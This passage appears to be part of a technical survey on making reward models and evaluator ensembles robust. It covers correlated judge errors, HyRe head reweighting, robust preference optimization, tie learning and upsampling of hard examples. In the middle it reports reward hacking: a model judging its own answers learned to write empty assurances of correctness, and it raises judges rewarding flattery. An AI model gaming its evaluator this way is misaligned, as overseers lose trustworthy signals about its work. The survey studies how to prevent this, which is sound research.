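*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on the average of an ensemble of n reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero, which isn't true if every model has learned to prefer longer responses. The paper leaves such systematic biases to future work.

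Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for partly correlated errors. If J judges have equally large errors with average correlation ρ, their mean is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their audit of real reward models, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8.

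They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every judge adds one point for flattery. The scores would be identical if flattery really made responses one point better, so telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence of quality. The shape-and-color example from *ZIN* has the same kind of ambiguity.

Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers from a very small language model on grade-school math problems. Choosing by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference within the noise. The full ensemble beat the average single judge by 2.8 points, a small gain but statistically distinguishable from zero. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the mean.

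Ensemble members from different model families can still fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems and rewarded it when an evaluator judged its answers correct. When the model served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with longer training as the model learned to write empty assurances that its answer was right. Averaging its judgment with those of three models from other families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and doing so for 1% worked nearly as well.

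Pretraining also affects which values a reward model favors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds systematic differences between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of language models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of preference data.

Some ensembles save compute by having their members share a pretrained network, but the members then share its errors too. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three reward models with one network that has three linear heads, and got similar results in a simulated test. In a comparison cited in *UMM-RM* (2025), another such design, which adds small trainable parts to a fixed network (LoRA), worked better than separate linear heads.

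### Reweighting many heads with a few labels

The members of an ensemble can also represent different hypotheses about what people want, in which case averaging them may be a mistake. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train one network with many heads and use a few labeled examples from the target conditions to weight the heads. DivDis, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, chooses a single head in a similar way.

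The method, HyRe, has three steps:

1. Attach the heads to a pretrained reward model and train them all on the same preference data. Each head's output also includes that of a fixed random network, which keeps the heads from becoming identical.
2. Collect a few labeled pairs from the target user or task, and count each head's errors on them.
3. Give head k a weight proportional to exp(−errors of head k), and use the weighted average of the heads' scores.

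With five labeled pairs, a head that makes no errors gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that makes two errors. Counting errors works better than adding up the usual logarithmic loss, because one mislabeled pair can make that loss very large.

A hundred heads add only 0.03% to the size of a 2-billion-parameter model, and reweighting them requires no further training. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of preference tests, with separate labels for each of its component datasets.

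| Accuracy (%) | 2-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| Heads weighted equally | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| Reweighted with 1 example | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| Reweighted with 5 examples | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| Reweighted with 10 examples | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best weights, found using test data | 93.1 | 97.2 |

For the smaller model, one example gave a worse result than the original and five gained only 0.1 points, although the paper presents one to five examples as enough to beat the best reward models of each size. The last row shows that much better combinations of the heads exist, but a few labels aren't enough to find them.

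Reweighting produces smaller gains than fine-tuning on the targeted judgments, but also smaller losses on others. Fine-tuning a reward model on judgments of harmlessness gave 73.3% accuracy on those judgments but 32.1% on judgments of helpfulness. Reweighting for harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness from 50.9% to 57.7% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 66.3% to 64.2%.

HyRe did no better than weighting its heads equally on four WILDS datasets, including CivilComments. Lee and colleagues suspect that none of the heads had learned the behavior those datasets require. HyRe has no loss term that makes the heads disagree, so they can all rely on the same shortcut.

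### Worst-case objectives and ties

Several methods apply distributionally robust optimization to preference data. Some use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one called Group Robust Preference Optimization, which computes a DPO loss for each of several preference datasets and minimizes their worst-case weighted sum. The idea is the same as in group DRO, but the groups reflect differences in what people want, so the method keeps one group's preferences from being overridden by those of others. It would target length bias only if someone defined the groups by length. *TPO* (2026) guards against shifts in the group weights, the prompts and the preference labels at once.

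Other versions need no groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. The best setting, which allowed a fifth of the probability to move from some examples to others, improved accuracy on RewardBench overall and on four sets of reasoning problems by between 2.4% and 23.4%. Larger shifts made the results worse.

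Training on the hardest examples is riskier with preference data than with bird photographs. Coste and colleagues say annotators typically agree 60% to 75% of the time, so many pairs with a high loss may have a debatable label. Just Train Twice would upweight these pairs along with the informative ones.

Training on ties, which are pairs of responses judged equally good, avoids having to guess which pairs are informative. If one response in a tie is longer, a reward model that relies on length will score the two differently, and training it to treat them as equal weakens that reliance. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) estimates how much each available tie would reduce reliance on spurious cues and trains on the most useful ones. Ties serve the same purpose as minority examples in image datasets, and they also require someone to judge quality separately from the suspected cue.

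### Repeating examples with hard features

The language-model training method most similar to Just Train Twice comes from Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*. They began with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They proved that in a simplified version of the transformer, the usual design for language models, sharpness-aware minimization spreads learning time more evenly over easy and hard features early in training. But on a 2.7-billion-parameter model, it took over six times as long as ordinary training and used twice the memory.

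They get a similar effect by changing the data:

1. Train a language model with 70 million parameters on a third of the data, and record its loss on every example at five points.
2. Cluster the examples into two sets by how their losses change over time. The set with the higher average loss contains the hard examples.
3. Repeat the hard examples, or add rephrased versions of them, and fine-tune the larger model on the result.

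About 38% of the examples in a collection of 262,000 math problems counted as hard. When the researchers fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, repeating the hard examples raised average accuracy on math benchmarks by up to a relative 18%. Repeating the same number of random examples made almost no difference, and repeating easy ones lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come from longer training. Rephrased versions of the hard examples helped less than exact copies, probably because only about half of them were still hard. Using both worked best.

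These benchmarks measure ordinary math accuracy, not whether the models stopped using a shortcut. The study also includes no group of examples where a known cue predicts the wrong answer. The researchers chose which checkpoint to report by its accuracy on the same benchmarks, which may inflate the scores.

### Which methods have been tested at this scale

Reward-model ensembles have the most direct evidence, which comes from both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. The evidence for HyRe comes from reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, but most of it is about accuracy on preference pairs. Only one test, again with summaries, measured the quality of chosen text. In that test, HyRe raised the win rate from 61.4% with equal weights to 63.5% with 16 labels. The evidence for upsampling comes only from fine-tuning small language models.

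Group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining were tested on the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments, using classifiers such as BERT that are far smaller than current chatbots. DivDis was also tested on MultiNLI. Those experiments measured the accuracy of fixed classifiers, so they don't show whether a reward model trained the same way would remain reliable if a chatbot's training exploited its errors. The main experiments with D-BAT used images, and those with input-gradient penalties used images and small tables of data. Gradient penalties would need to be adapted for text because words, unlike pixel values, can't change by tiny amounts.
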